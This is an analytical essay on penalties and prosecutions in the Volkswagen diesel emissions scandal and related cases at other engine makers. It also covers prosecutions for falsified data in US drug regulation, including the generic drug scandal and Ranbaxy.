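The second count, obstruction of justice, was for deleting documents. In late August 2015, Volkswagen's American lawyers were preparing a litigation hold, an instruction to keep all records relevant to a legal dispute. A company lawyer in Germany told engineers that the hold was coming and that they should check their documents. Several understood this as advice to delete them. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, and at least two asked people at an outside engineering company to do the same. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files and reported the deletions itself, which helped it when prosecutors calculated the fine.

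At the plea hearing, a prosecutor said the scheme "went to the top of the organization", as Fortune (2017) reported. But the agreed statement of facts describes six supervisors, all below the company's management board.

### The money, by legal basis

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* separates the penalties from the earlier settlements over the cars, whereas many headline totals add the two together.

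| Legal basis | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US criminal fine, three felony counts (2017) | $2.8 billion | Punishment |
| US civil penalties, Clean Air Act and customs law (2017) | $1.45 billion | Punishment |
| US civil penalty under a financial fraud statute, over securities backed by car loans (2017) | $50 million | Punishment |
| US settlement for 2.0-litre cars (June 2016) | $14.7 billion | Mostly buybacks, repairs and environmental mitigation |
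| US settlement for 3.0-litre cars (December 2016) | $1 billion | The same |
| German administrative fines on Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche (2018–2019) | About €2.3 billion | Almost entirely recovery of profits |
| *All US commitments by January 2017* | *Up to $22 billion* | *Includes the US rows above* |
| *Worldwide fines and settlements by September 2020* | *More than $33 billion* | *Includes everything above* |

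The US rows add up to $20 billion. Most of the remaining $2 billion went to dealers and individual states, including $153.8 million to California. The worldwide figure comes from an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2020), which did not break it down by legal basis, so it can't be used to work out how much was punishment.

German law does not recognise corporate crimes, so prosecutors there imposed administrative fines of €1 billion on Volkswagen, €800 million on Audi and €535 million on Porsche. Only €5 million of Volkswagen's fine was a penalty for failing to supervise its staff. The other €995 million was to recover what the company had gained.

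The US criminal fine was also much smaller than the range under the sentencing guidelines. Prosecutors put the loss at $8.54 billion, after halving their estimate to allow for the risk of a contested hearing. The guideline range was two to four times that loss, or $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion, because senior staff had taken part and employees had obstructed the investigation. Without the halving, the bottom of the range would have been $34.2 billion.

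Prosecutors started at the bottom of the guideline range and took off about 20% for cooperation, leaving about $13.7 billion. They then subtracted $11 billion for what Volkswagen had agreed to pay car owners and an environmental trust. The result was about $2.7 billion, close to the $2.8 billion fine the parties agreed on. Volkswagen neither endorsed nor contested this calculation. The fine was 8% of the guideline maximum and 16% of the minimum.

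The $11 billion is the present value of payments already in the table's settlement rows, so adding it to them would count the same money twice. The credit makes some sense because a dollar paid to a car owner does more good than a dollar paid to the Treasury. But it also means that each dollar of compensation replaced a dollar of punishment. Without the credit, the criminal fine would have been about $23,200 per car.

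For about 590,000 cars, the actual figures were:

- $4,750 per car for the criminal fine
- $7,300 per car for all federal penalties, criminal and civil
- $37,300 per car for all US commitments, at most

The last figure matters most for deterrence. The case looks much milder as punishment, since penalties made up only about a fifth of the total. Investors apparently found the deal tolerable, as Volkswagen's shares rose 3.4% on the news to their highest level since the scandal broke. They may have expected worse or been glad that the amount was settled.

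In the plea agreement, Volkswagen promised not to seek reimbursement of the fine from anyone or deduct it from its taxes.

IAV, an outside engineering firm from Germany, pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy in the same case. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with IAV, both sides accepted that the company could not pay even the lowest fine under the guidelines, which was at least $58 million on the most lenient calculation. They agreed on $35 million to avoid endangering the firm's survival. This is an example of Coffee's deterrence trap, though prosecutors also considered IAV's role minor.

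### What the monitor found

The court accepted the plea in April 2017 and put Volkswagen on probation for three years under an independent monitor, former deputy attorney general Larry Thompson, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. His job was to judge whether the company's new controls could prevent another fraud, not to reinvestigate the old one.

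Thompson could ask for documents, visit sites and interview staff. Volkswagen had to adopt his recommendations within about five months of his first report, or propose an alternative. If he found a new defeat device or a false statement to a US agency, he could report it to prosecutors at any time, and was expected to bypass the company if senior managers were involved. His remit did not cover Porsche, although some of its cars had contained defeat devices.

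Thompson's reports to prosecutors were confidential, so the public evidence comes from his parallel role auditing Volkswagen's compliance with its civil settlements. In August 2018 he found that the company had only just begun taking the steps needed to prevent another scandal, according to NAFUSA (2018), an association of former US attorneys. DW's *VW auditor* (2018) reports that he also disputed some of the company's claims that legal privilege allowed it to withhold information from him. Volkswagen promised to improve.

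In October 2019 the Justice Department and Thompson gave Volkswagen another 90 days to test its new measures, according to *Independent monitor*, a page of the company's annual report. In his last audit report, in June 2020, Thompson found no new violations of the civil settlements. In a closing statement that Volkswagen published, he called the company "a better organization today than it was three years ago" and said it would need to stay vigilant.

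That is moderately good evidence that Volkswagen changed its procedures, but weaker evidence of honesty, because the detailed reports are secret and a company under daily observation has a strong incentive to follow the rules. The civil settlement added a more direct check by requiring Volkswagen to test its vehicles on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating.

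### Four other engine makers

Daimler, Fiat Chrysler, Cummins and Hino all settled with US authorities after Volkswagen did. All four had begun the conduct they settled over before September 2015.

| Company | US penalties | Legal basis | Vehicles or engines, and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler | $875 million (2020) | Civil claims, Clean Air Act and California law | About 250,000 vehicles, model years 2009–2016 |
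| Fiat Chrysler | $305 million (2019) | Civil claims, Clean Air Act and California law | Over 100,000 vehicles, model years 2014–2016; conduct from at least 2010 |
| | $96.1 million fine and $203.6 million forfeiture (2022) | Guilty plea to conspiracy | The same vehicles |
| Cummins | $1.675 billion (2024) | Civil claims, Clean Air Act and California law | 630,000 vehicles with alleged defeat devices, model years 2013–2019; a further 330,000 with undisclosed software, model years 2019–2023 |
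| Hino | $525 million (2025) | Civil claims, mainly Clean Air Act | About 110,000 engines; false applications from 2010 to 2019 |
| | $521.8 million fine (2025) | Guilty plea to conspiracy | Over 105,000 of the same engines, sold until 2022 |

Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz cars, settled without admitting liability, so the allegations against it remain unproven. Fiat Chrysler's American company admitted that it had misled regulators and customers about its emission controls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FCA US LLC Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy* gives the amounts, and Insurance Journal (2022) dates the start of the conduct to 2010 or earlier. The last model year in both cases, 2016, was arriving in showrooms just as the Volkswagen scandal broke, so the dates are weak evidence of how either company reacted to it.

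Cummins supplied engines for Ram pickup trucks and applied for the certificates itself. According to EPA's *2024 Cummins Inc. Vehicle Emission Control Violations Settlement*, Cummins's software reduced emission controls during ordinary driving in trucks up to model year 2019. If so, Cummins kept supplying engines with defeat devices for about three model years after Volkswagen was exposed. For the 2019 to 2023 trucks, EPA alleged only the lesser charge that Cummins had failed to disclose software functions, and it did not order a recall of the 2020 to 2023 models. Cummins said it had "seen no evidence that anyone acted in bad faith", according to *Cummins agrees to pay nearly $1.7B* in its local newspaper, The Republic, and no court has decided the question.

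Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, is the clearest case of falsification that continued after the Volkswagen scandal, because Hino pleaded guilty. Its engineers altered test data, ran tests improperly and sometimes reported results for tests they had never run, according to EPA's *Hino Motors Clean Air Act Settlement Summary*. They did this in applications for more than 50 engine families and continued until 2019, four years after the scandal broke and two years after Volkswagen's guilty plea.

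The official total for Hino is over $1.6 billion, made up of the criminal fine and a forfeiture of $1.087 billion. According to FleetOwner's *Hino’s guilty plea includes historic $1.6B penalties*, the forfeiture already includes the civil settlements, the recall and the mitigation programme, so adding the $525 million civil penalty would count it twice. EPA set that penalty partly according to Hino's financial condition. It also voided the certificates for all the affected engines, and the court barred Hino from importing its own diesel engines for five years. The import ban may hurt Hino more than the fine because the company depends on selling trucks.

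Hino paid about $9,500 per engine in fines and civil penalties combined, compared with $7,300 per car for Volkswagen and $3,500 per vehicle for Daimler. Cummins paid the largest civil penalty in the history of the Clean Air Act, but its total was about $1,700 per truck if all 960,000 trucks are counted, less than a quarter of Volkswagen's per-car amount.

### Did Volkswagen's penalty deter the others?

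Volkswagen's penalty did not stop Hino from cheating, and the allegations against Cummins suggest that it did not stop Cummins either. This is evidence against the idea that one enormous fine will end cheating across an industry. But Hino was already cheating in September 2015, and Cummins allegedly was too. To stop, Hino would have had to explain why its new test results were so much worse than the old ones, or withdraw engines from sale. A company that has never cheated can stay honest without exposing past misconduct, so the same threat should work better on it.

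None of the four companies started its scheme after Volkswagen's exposure, but this is only weak evidence that the exposure deterred new cheating, because cases take years to surface. EPA found the Cummins devices in 2018 and announced the settlement in 2024, and Hino filed its first false applications 15 years before its guilty plea. A scheme that began in 2018 might still be undiscovered. Nobody can count the companies that quietly removed their cheating software in late 2015, since they never appear in court records.

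The chance of detection changed at the same time as the penalty. In 2015, EPA warned manufacturers that it would run special tests with non-standard driving patterns. EPA's *United States and California Announce Diesel Engine Manufacturer Cummins Inc. Agrees* (2024) attributes the discovery of the Cummins devices to the follow-up to that warning. EPA caught Hino through its own confirmatory tests. If fewer companies cheated after 2015, the new tests may have contributed as much as Volkswagen's fine, and these cases are not enough to separate the two effects. In these cases, including Volkswagen's, outside measurement found what the makers' own reports had hidden.

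### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The Hino settlement was announced on 15 January 2025, five days before a new administration took office in Washington, and the new officials carried it through. In EPA's *Court Sentences Hino Motors Ltd., a Toyota Subsidiary* (2025), published that March, the acting head of the Justice Department's environment division said it was committed to prosecuting fraud and enforcing the emissions standards, and complained that Hino had gained an unfair advantage over American companies. His statement is some evidence that policy towards manufacturers that lie has not changed, although the new administration inherited the case and Hino is a foreign company.

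In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems, but would continue civil enforcement. Most such cases involve repair shops and parts sellers who disable the emission controls of trucks already on the road. The announcement did not cover false statements in a manufacturer's application for a certificate, so prosecutors can still charge the offences to which Volkswagen, Fiat Chrysler and Hino pleaded guilty.

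## What happened to Volkswagen's managers

Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty within sixteen months of being exposed, but German courts were still trying its managers after eleven years. Courts in the United States and Germany have convicted at least nine people from Volkswagen and Audi. Two of them, both sentenced in the United States, have served prison terms. The most senior is Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi. No court has reached a verdict on Martin Winterkorn, who ran the whole group until September 2015.

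The table counts time from EPA's announcement on 18 September 2015 to the first sentence.

| Person | Position | Charge | Court | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer | Conspiracy | Detroit | Guilty plea; 40 months in prison, $200,000 fine | 1 year 11 months |
| Oliver Schmidt | Head of the US environment office | Conspiracy, Clean Air Act offence | Detroit | Guilty plea; 7 years in prison, $400,000 fine | 2 years 2 months |
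| Richard Dorenkamp, Bernd Gottweis, Jürgen Peter | Heads or staff of exhaust treatment and quality management | Conspiracy, with Clean Air Act or wire fraud counts | Detroit | Indicted in January 2017; no trial | – |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | Fraud | Munich | 1 year 9 months, suspended, and €1.1 million; final | 7 years 9 months |
| Two co-defendants | Engine developers | Fraud | Munich | Suspended prison terms; final | 7 years 9 months |
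| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel-engine development | Fraud (also indicted in Detroit) | Braunschweig | 4 years 6 months in prison; under appeal | 9 years 8 months |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | Fraud | Braunschweig | 2 years 7 months in prison; under appeal | 9 years 8 months |
| Fourth defendant | Department head | Fraud | Braunschweig | 1 year 10 months, suspended; under appeal | 9 years 8 months |
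| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Head of development, Volkswagen brand | Fraud (also indicted in Detroit) | Braunschweig | 1 year 3 months, suspended; under appeal | 9 years 8 months |
| Martin Winterkorn | Chief executive of Volkswagen | Conspiracy and wire fraud (US); fraud (Germany) | Detroit, Braunschweig | No US trial; German trial provisionally stayed in July 2025 | – |

### Why only two people went to prison in the United States

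American courts punished the people they could reach in the United States. Liang, who had helped develop the software, was living in California when he pleaded guilty in September 2016. Schmidt had run the Michigan office that dealt with regulators, then returned to Germany. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the indictment of Schmidt and five colleagues, it reported that agents had arrested him in Miami on 7 January 2017, during a visit. He pleaded guilty that August. The department believed the other five were in Germany.

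The managers in Germany were safe from American courts because Article 16 of the German constitution forbids extraditing German citizens. The law can make exceptions for other EU countries and international courts, but not for the United States. The same rule protects Winterkorn, whom American prosecutors also charged in 2018. American federal courts don't begin a trial without the defendant, so these charges stay open and mainly limit where the accused can safely travel. Germany can still try its own citizens, but moving a prosecution there makes a large difference to how long the case takes and probably to the sentence.

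Schmidt and Neusser make the best comparison. Schmidt worked directly for Neusser from February 2015. The same American indictment accused both men of misleading regulators after the road study of 2014, and it also accused Neusser of encouraging engineers to hide the software in 2012. An American court sentenced Schmidt to seven years in prison. More than seven years later, a German court gave Neusser a suspended sentence of fifteen months. Part of the gap may come from the charges and the evidence, since Schmidt was convicted over lies to regulators and Neusser of fraud. Even so, it seems very unlikely that a court in Detroit would have suspended Neusser's sentence.

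Schmidt's sentence was quick and severe, so it is the part of the case most likely to have frightened managers at other companies, but nobody knows whether it did. The corporate fines, EPA's new tests and the two prison sentences all came within about two years of one another, and one company's history can't show which of them, if any, changed behaviour elsewhere.

### Munich: the only final German verdict

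A Munich court convicted Stadler and two co-defendants in June 2023, in the first German criminal judgment of the affair. Stadler had reached an agreement with the court, according to inSüdthüringen's *Neuer Dieselprozess*, but his lawyers appealed. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, rejected the appeals in December 2025, according to Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025*. The judgment became final a little over ten years after the scandal was exposed.

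Stadler earned between €3.7 million and €5.2 million a year from 2015 to 2017, so his €1.1 million payment was roughly three months' pay. He was convicted of letting sales of affected cars continue after the scandal broke, so the conviction doesn't establish that he knew about the software when Audi first applied for its certificates. Audi's board members at the time say they learned of the illegal software in the 3.0-litre engines only from the EPA's notice of November 2015.

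Munich prosecutors charged three more former members of Audi's management board in August 2020. The court dropped one case in exchange for a payment, which German law allows without a conviction, and opened trials against the other two.

### Braunschweig: four convictions and four more trials

The main cases against Volkswagen's own staff are in Braunschweig, the court district that includes the company's headquarters. On 26 May 2025 the regional court there convicted Hadler, Jelden, Neusser and a former department head. It classed the fraud as especially serious and put the loss to buyers at about €2.1 billion. All four appealed. The verdicts are not final until the Federal Court of Justice rules, and the two prison terms are unlikely to begin before then.

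*4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that prosecutors asked for prison terms of two to four years and thought a suspended sentence appropriate for only one of the four managers. The defence asked for three acquittals and a warning. The court sentenced Hadler to four and a half years, six months more than the longest term prosecutors had requested, but suspended two of the four sentences.

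The sentences matched neither the defendants' rank nor the number of cars involved. Neusser was the most senior defendant and received the shortest term. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) links Hadler's conviction to more than 2 million vehicles and Jelden's to nearly 3 million, yet Hadler's term is almost two years longer. One possible explanation comes from the American indictment, which alleges that Hadler chaired the meeting at which engineers disagreed about the project, and that he let it go ahead knowing that the cars could pass only with the software. Neusser took over engine development in October 2011, about three years after the cars went on sale. If the German judges saw the facts in a similar way, they punished the person who approved the cheating more heavily than a superior who took over after it had begun.

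This first trial took nearly four years and 175 hearing days, according to Volksstimme's *Neues Großverfahren im VW-Dieselskandal startet im November*. That is about four days a month. When it ended, four more cases against 31 people were waiting, as cash.ch reported. All four have now reached trial and are running in parallel:

- Since November 2025 the court has been trying four men and a woman, some of them former executives, for fraud, tax evasion and illegal advertising.
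- Since April 2026 it has been trying five people from Volkswagen and a supplier for helping to develop the software. Prosecutors say that they wanted high profits for the company because their own salaries and bonuses would benefit.
- Another trial opened later in 2026. In April the court expected the two cases then outstanding to have seven and nine defendants.
- The last trial opened on 24 November 2026 with six defendants, after the court dropped the case against a seventh on conditions. Prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the illegal software and failing to stop production and sales, and according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026) they count more than nine million affected vehicles.

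None of these defendants has been convicted, and two defence lawyers in the last trial have already called for acquittals. The news agency dpa-AFX reports in *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* that the court has scheduled more than 150 hearings, two a week, up to December 2028. By then 22 years will have passed since the earliest acts in the indictment. If appeals take as long as they did in Stadler's case, the verdicts will become final around mid-2031.

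### Why the German cases are so slow

Liang and Schmidt pleaded guilty in the United States, so prosecutors there never had to prove the scheme to a jury. Most of the German defendants have contested the charges.

Judges in a contested German case must also hear the relevant evidence themselves and can't just adopt another panel's findings. A court in Hanover faces the same task in a planned trial of four former executives of Continental, a supplier accused of aiding the fraud. The court's spokesman told dpa-AFX, in wallstreet-online's *VW-Abgasaffäre ohne Ende*, that the judges would have to establish for themselves what Volkswagen's people had done before they could decide whether anyone at Continental had helped. Each of the five Braunschweig trials therefore has to go over much of the same history.

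The six defendants in the last trial have one to three lawyers each, which brings the number of participants above 30, and the judges had to borrow a larger courtroom. Prosecutors filed the indictment in 2021, so the defendants waited about five years for the first hearing. Their lawyers have criticized this delay too.

Delay weakens a personal penalty even when a conviction eventually comes. Few people give prison in twenty years as much weight as prison next year, although Becker's condition treats them the same. The managers who make the important decisions also tend to be late in their careers. Dorenkamp was 68 and Gottweis 69 when the Americans indicted them, and both would now be in their late seventies.

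Winterkorn was due to stand trial with the first four defendants in September 2021, but the court separated his case because of his health. His own trial began in September 2024 but stopped after a few days. In July 2025 the court stayed it provisionally because he was unfit to stand trial. The trial could resume if he recovers, but he was already 78 when the other four were convicted. He denies any criminal responsibility and is presumed innocent.

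### Were the engineers scapegoats?

The four people convicted in May 2025 say they are scapegoats. Ferdinand Dudenhöffer, a car industry analyst, also said the case had for now ended "with scapegoats", according to Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025). One defence lawyer called it a catastrophe to be in court without Winterkorn. The prosecutors were also unhappy about his absence and filed a complaint.

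The claim could mean that the four were innocent or that people above them escaped punishment. The court rejected the first, and the appeals will settle it. The second may well be true, even if all four are guilty. "Engineers" is also a little misleading, because Hadler ran diesel-engine development and Neusser sat on the management board of the Volkswagen brand. Both were powerful, two or three levels below the chief executive. There has been no judgment about the level above them.

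To prove fraud by someone at that level, prosecutors have to show what he knew about the software, not just that he knew the cars emitted too much on the road. Volkswagen's position depends on this difference. The company maintains in its annual report that staff developed the software from 2006 without the knowledge of the group's management board, whose members learned of it only in the summer of 2015. It says that after the 2014 road study, the people who prepared its accounts thought the problem could be fixed fairly cheaply. Even in the summer of 2015 the company expected a manageable bill, partly because an American law firm had advised that the authorities had settled similar cases amicably.

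Prosecutors allege that Winterkorn knew about the illegal software by May 2014. Staff put a memo about the road study in his weekend post that month, but Volkswagen has said that no record shows whether he read it. It is typically difficult to prove what a senior manager knew, because the only evidence may be a document that somebody sent him, rather than the data, code and emails that a test engineer leaves behind. Employees also deleted files in August 2015, and some of these may never be recovered.

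Volkswagen's account deserves some caution. Investors are claiming about €4.3 billion for losses on its shares in a test case that has been running since 2018, and evidence that the board knew earlier could help them. The account may still be true, but the company has the best access to the evidence and a strong financial reason to blame people lower in the company.

The Braunschweig hearings have led to more than 30 proceedings against witnesses suspected of lying. If even some of these suspicions are right, the judges have been trying to work out who knew what partly from the testimony of people who were still lying about it a decade later.

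The criminal cases show that personal liability can reach senior managers at a large company, including heads of department, a brand's development chief and, in Stadler's case, a member of the group's management board. Liability becomes less common towards the top, where prosecutors must prove what the defendants knew and where the defendants are oldest. The trial that opened in November 2026 could change this pattern, because its defendants are accused of failing to stop the fraud rather than designing it.

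### Who paid when Volkswagen claimed damages

Volkswagen also had civil claims against its former managers. These were easier to prove than criminal charges, because the company had to show only that a manager had breached his duties to it, not that he took part in the fraud. It settled the claims in June 2021. *D&O and Dieselgate* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Beiten, puts the total settlement at about €288 million.

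| Payer | Amount | Share | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' and officers' insurers | About €270 million | 94% | Money |
| Winterkorn | €11.2 million | 4% | Partly by giving up claims against the companies |
| Stadler | €4.1 million | 1.4% | Entirely by giving up such claims |
| Other former managers | About €2.7 million | 1% | Separate settlements |

The diesel affair had cost Volkswagen about €32.2 billion by the end of 2020, and the package recovered a little under 1% of that. The Federal Court of Justice's later ruling, *Urteil II ZR 154/23* (2025), gives the details. Winterkorn had earned about €15 million a year from 2012 to 2014, so his contribution equalled about nine months' pay. Stadler's equalled roughly a year of his own pay. Volkswagen also promised to cover, under certain conditions, outsiders' claims against the two men, and never to sue the roughly 170 other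 people insured under the policy.

Insurance thus absorbed nearly all of a penalty meant for managers, which comes close to the problem that Admati and colleagues described in theory. Volkswagen had already helped its leaders in 2020, when it paid €9 million to end a criminal case against its chairman, Hans Dieter Pötsch, and its then chief executive, Herbert Diess. Prosecutors had accused them of informing investors too late, which both men denied.

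Volkswagen had a reasonable case for the settlement. MarketBeat's *Volkswagen AGM* (2026), an automated summary of a shareholders' meeting, reports that the company still puts the damage attributable to Winterkorn at about €2.5 billion and thinks full recovery would be unrealistic even if it won in court. Suing him would have meant years of hearings with an uncertain result, and the insurers would have paid nothing in 2021. The Federal Court of Justice accepted that a company may weigh factors such as further damage to its reputation and the time a lawsuit takes from its managers. These are good reasons for a company to settle, but they have little to do with deterring the next chief executive, and German law leaves the decision mostly to the company and its shareholders.

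The argument that Winterkorn couldn't pay would be stronger if Volkswagen had shown what he owned. SdK, a German association for small investors, has asked the company to find out and publish his assets. It points to his reported earnings of around €120 million while in office.

Shareholders approved the deal in July 2021 with more than 99% of the votes. Two lower courts upheld the approval, but on 30 September 2025 the Federal Court of Justice struck down the part that concerned the insurers. Volkswagen had not properly told shareholders in the meeting invitation that this part also released most other executives from liability, Insurance Journal reported. The court sent the settlements with Winterkorn and Stadler back to the appeals court because Volkswagen had not let shareholders ask about the two men's assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With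 Ex-CEO* (2025). The judges did not find that the managers had paid too little, and they held that courts should normally review the terms of such a settlement only for abuse.

Volkswagen put the matter to its shareholders again on 18 June 2026. The insurers' share had risen to €277.7 million because the American insurer Berkshire, which had refused to take part in 2021, added €7.7 million. Winterkorn's contribution stayed the same. SdK has challenged the new resolutions before the regional court in Hanover. It argues that the large shareholders, some of whom have seats on the supervisory board, are protecting themselves and people close to them from further claims. In 2021 the three largest held about 90% of the votes, but the appeals court found that the remaining shareholders had cast more than 99% of their votes the same way.

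## Prosecutions for false data in drug regulation

Unlike Volkswagen, which had to write software that could pass a physical test, a drug maker can sometimes deceive the FDA by writing down different numbers, because reviewers mostly see the company's records rather than its experiments. US prosecutors have won dozens of convictions, including some of company presidents, for such false records and the bribes that sometimes went with them. But in the main corporate case, against the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, they had charged no executive by the time the company pleaded guilty.

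### The generic drug scandal

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug that is no longer under patent. Since 1984, US makers of generics have not had to repeat the original clinical trials. They mainly have to show bioequivalence, meaning the copy delivers the same amount of the active ingredient to the bloodstream at about the same speed. Prices fall quickly once several copies are on sale, so the first company to win approval earns the most.

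In 1987 some generic drug makers noticed that FDA was approving their rivals' applications faster than their own. The agency would not investigate without proof, according to Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014), written by a former FDA official who dealt with the congressional investigators. One of the companies, Mylan Laboratories, hired a private investigator, who searched the household trash of Charles Chang, an official in FDA's generic drugs division, and found evidence that Chang had accepted furniture and a free trip from a competitor, American Therapeutics. The prosecutor later said the case would have been difficult to bring if Chang had been careful about what he threw away, according to Associated Press' *Generic Drug Industry Still Facing Fallout Of Probe* (1992).

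Some companies paid to have their applications reviewed sooner, while others may have gained little more than goodwill. A senior vice-president of Par Pharmaceuticals gave about $4,500 to the FDA branch chief who supervised the chemists reviewing Par's applications. The sentencing judge saw no evidence of a favour in return and compared the money to insurance against unfriendly reviewers, according to FDA's *Ashok Patel; Denial of Hearing and Final Debarment Order* (1994).

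The bribery investigation then uncovered false data. Lachman Consultants' account describes companies that kept two sets of manufacturing instructions, one for the factory and one for FDA, and records that showed several products being made on the same machine at the same time. Bolar had to show that its copy of the blood-pressure drug Dyazide was bioequivalent to the original. It emptied the brand-name capsules into its own shells, so the test compared Dyazide with itself. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet listed six companies that FDA had found to have falsified application data: Bolar, Vitarine, Par, Quad, Superpharm and Quantum.

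By October 1992, courts had convicted seven drug companies, one laboratory and 29 individuals, and fines had reached $20 million. Lachman Consultants, a participant in the events, gives an unofficial final count of 22 companies, 70 individuals from the industry and the FDA, and more than $50 million in fines. If companies had paid the whole $50 million, they would have paid an average of about $2.3 million each.

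The early sentences were light by later standards. Quad was fined $250,000 and its parent company, Par, $150,000, according to Pink Sheet's *Par/Quad Fined Over $400,000 for Illegal Gratuities*. Quad's founder and former president, Dilip Shah, was fined as much as Quad and had to serve 60 days of an 18-month jail term, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Founder of Generic Drug Firm Fined, Gets Jail Term in Bribery* (1989). Chang, who had taken more than $78,000, received a $10,000 fine and a year of work release, in which a prisoner leaves custody during the day to work, according to Pink Sheet. All of these sentences were for illegal payments, which are probably easier to trace to an executive than a false laboratory record.

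### Ranbaxy

After the scandal, the FDA required generic drug makers to produce three large trial batches, undergo an inspection and have an independent company run the bioequivalence tests. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), an investigation based on more than 1,000 confidential company documents, describes how Ranbaxy got around these rules. Former employees told Eban that the company tested small research batches and presented them to the FDA as large ones. Sometimes it tested brand-name drugs in place of its own, much as Bolar had done.

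Data from outside laboratories could also be dishonest. In 2004, World Health Organization (WHO) inspectors examined tests of Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs at Vimta, an Indian laboratory, and found identical results for different patients. Vimta says it carried out its studies properly and did not know what Ranbaxy had submitted to the WHO.

The inspection alarmed Ranbaxy's new head of research, Rajinder Kumar. He asked a colleague, Dinesh Thakur, to find out how far the problem went. Thakur gave each of his project managers a region of the world and told them to compare the company's manufacturing data with its claims to regulators. Within ten days they had enough for a preliminary report. According to the report, for example, Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000.

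In late 2004 Kumar presented the findings to five members of the board's scientific committee, including the board's chairman and the chief executive, Brian Tempest. According to his slides, data had been fabricated for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and telling regulators. By his account, he got no support, and he resigned within two days. Tempest declined to comment to Eban.

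Thakur left Ranbaxy in April 2005 and wrote to regulators that August, at first under a false name. FDA inspected the company's factory at Paonta Sahib in February 2006. The inspectors found that staff routinely discarded raw data, and that the chambers for ageing drug samples were full of stray samples with no logbooks to identify them. FDA had found nothing wrong at the same factory in December 2004, when it had no inside information. It had also given Ranbaxy almost three months' notice of the 2006 visit, so Thakur's information may have mattered more than the inspection.

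In May 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies: one count of selling adulterated drugs, two of failing to file required reports, and four under section 1001, the general false-statement offence (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*). The plea covered much less than Thakur had alleged. The four false-statement counts concerned the dates of stability tests on four antibiotics.

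In a stability test, the maker stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at fixed intervals, such as three, six and nine months, to establish how long the drug lasts. Ranbaxy told FDA that it was following this procedure. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* sets out what it admitted doing instead:

- It ran some tests weeks or months after the dates it reported.
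- It ran tests that should have been months apart on the same day, or within a few days of each other.
- It kept samples for unknown periods in a refrigerator, where drugs generally break down more slowly, and did not tell FDA.

Prosecutors may have preferred the counts about false dates because a date is either true or false. Ranbaxy could not explain a false date by claiming that it had interpreted an ambiguous procedure differently, a defense available to companies that leave out unfavorable test runs.

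The two reporting counts concerned drugs that had failed tests after going on sale. Ranbaxy learned in January 2003 that a batch of its acne drug Sotret had failed, but kept distributing the batch in the United States for another 13 months. FDA requires companies to report such a failure within three working days.

Ranbaxy paid $500 million, made up of a $130 million criminal fine, a $20 million forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims under the False Claims Act and similar state laws. The civil settlement involved no finding of liability beyond what the company admitted in its plea. Thakur, who had sued on the government's behalf in 2007, received about $48.6 million, or 21% of the federal share of the civil settlement.

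Ranbaxy and the government agreed that the company had gained $100 million from the crimes. By Becker's condition, $150 million in criminal penalties would deter such crimes only if the chance of punishment were above two in three. Including the civil payments, for a total of $500 million, lowers the required chance to one in five. The true threshold is probably higher, because the civil claims covered more conduct and more years than the plea, and Ranbaxy's gain from all of it was presumably more than $100 million.

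The penalty also came more than eight years after Kumar's presentation. Malvinder Singh had succeeded Tempest as chief executive, and in 2008 he and his brother sold their 34% of the company to the Japanese drug maker Daiichi Sankyo for $2 billion. By 2013 Daiichi was the majority owner, so its shareholders bore most of the penalty. Daiichi later won damages from the sellers in arbitration for concealing information about the US investigations. Singh denied any impropriety to Eban.

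In November 2011, before the case ended, FDA allowed Ranbaxy to keep its temporary exclusive right to sell generic Lipitor, a widely used cholesterol drug. Sales in the first six months were $600 million before costs, more than the entire settlement. FDA allowed this because it judges applications factory by factory, and the data problems had occurred at other sites. Ranbaxy had planned to make the drug at one of its Indian factories but moved production to the United States after FDA blacklisted that site.

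When Ranbaxy pleaded guilty, prosecutors had not charged any current or former executive. Three managers were parties, along with the company, to a 2012 consent decree, a court-approved agreement that restricted what Ranbaxy could make and sell until it corrected its practices. The decree gave the managers legal duties for the future but did not punish them. Kumar's slides would have been unusually direct evidence of what senior people knew, better than anything made public about Winterkorn. But the slides were about filings around the world in 2004, and prosecutors would still have had to connect a particular executive to the false test dates that the company sent to FDA in 2006 and 2007.

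### Clinic staff who invented trial data

Prosecutors have been much more successful against the small clinics that drug companies hire to run parts of their trials. At AMB Research Center in Miami, the owner and a pharmacy technician falsified hundreds of pages or more to make it appear that patients were taking part in a trial. They billed $277,920 for the work, according to *Florida pharmacy technician and clinic owner sentenced for clinical trial fraud* in Becker's Hospital Review. Their sentences appear in a Justice Department release republished by NADDI, an association of drug-diversion investigators.

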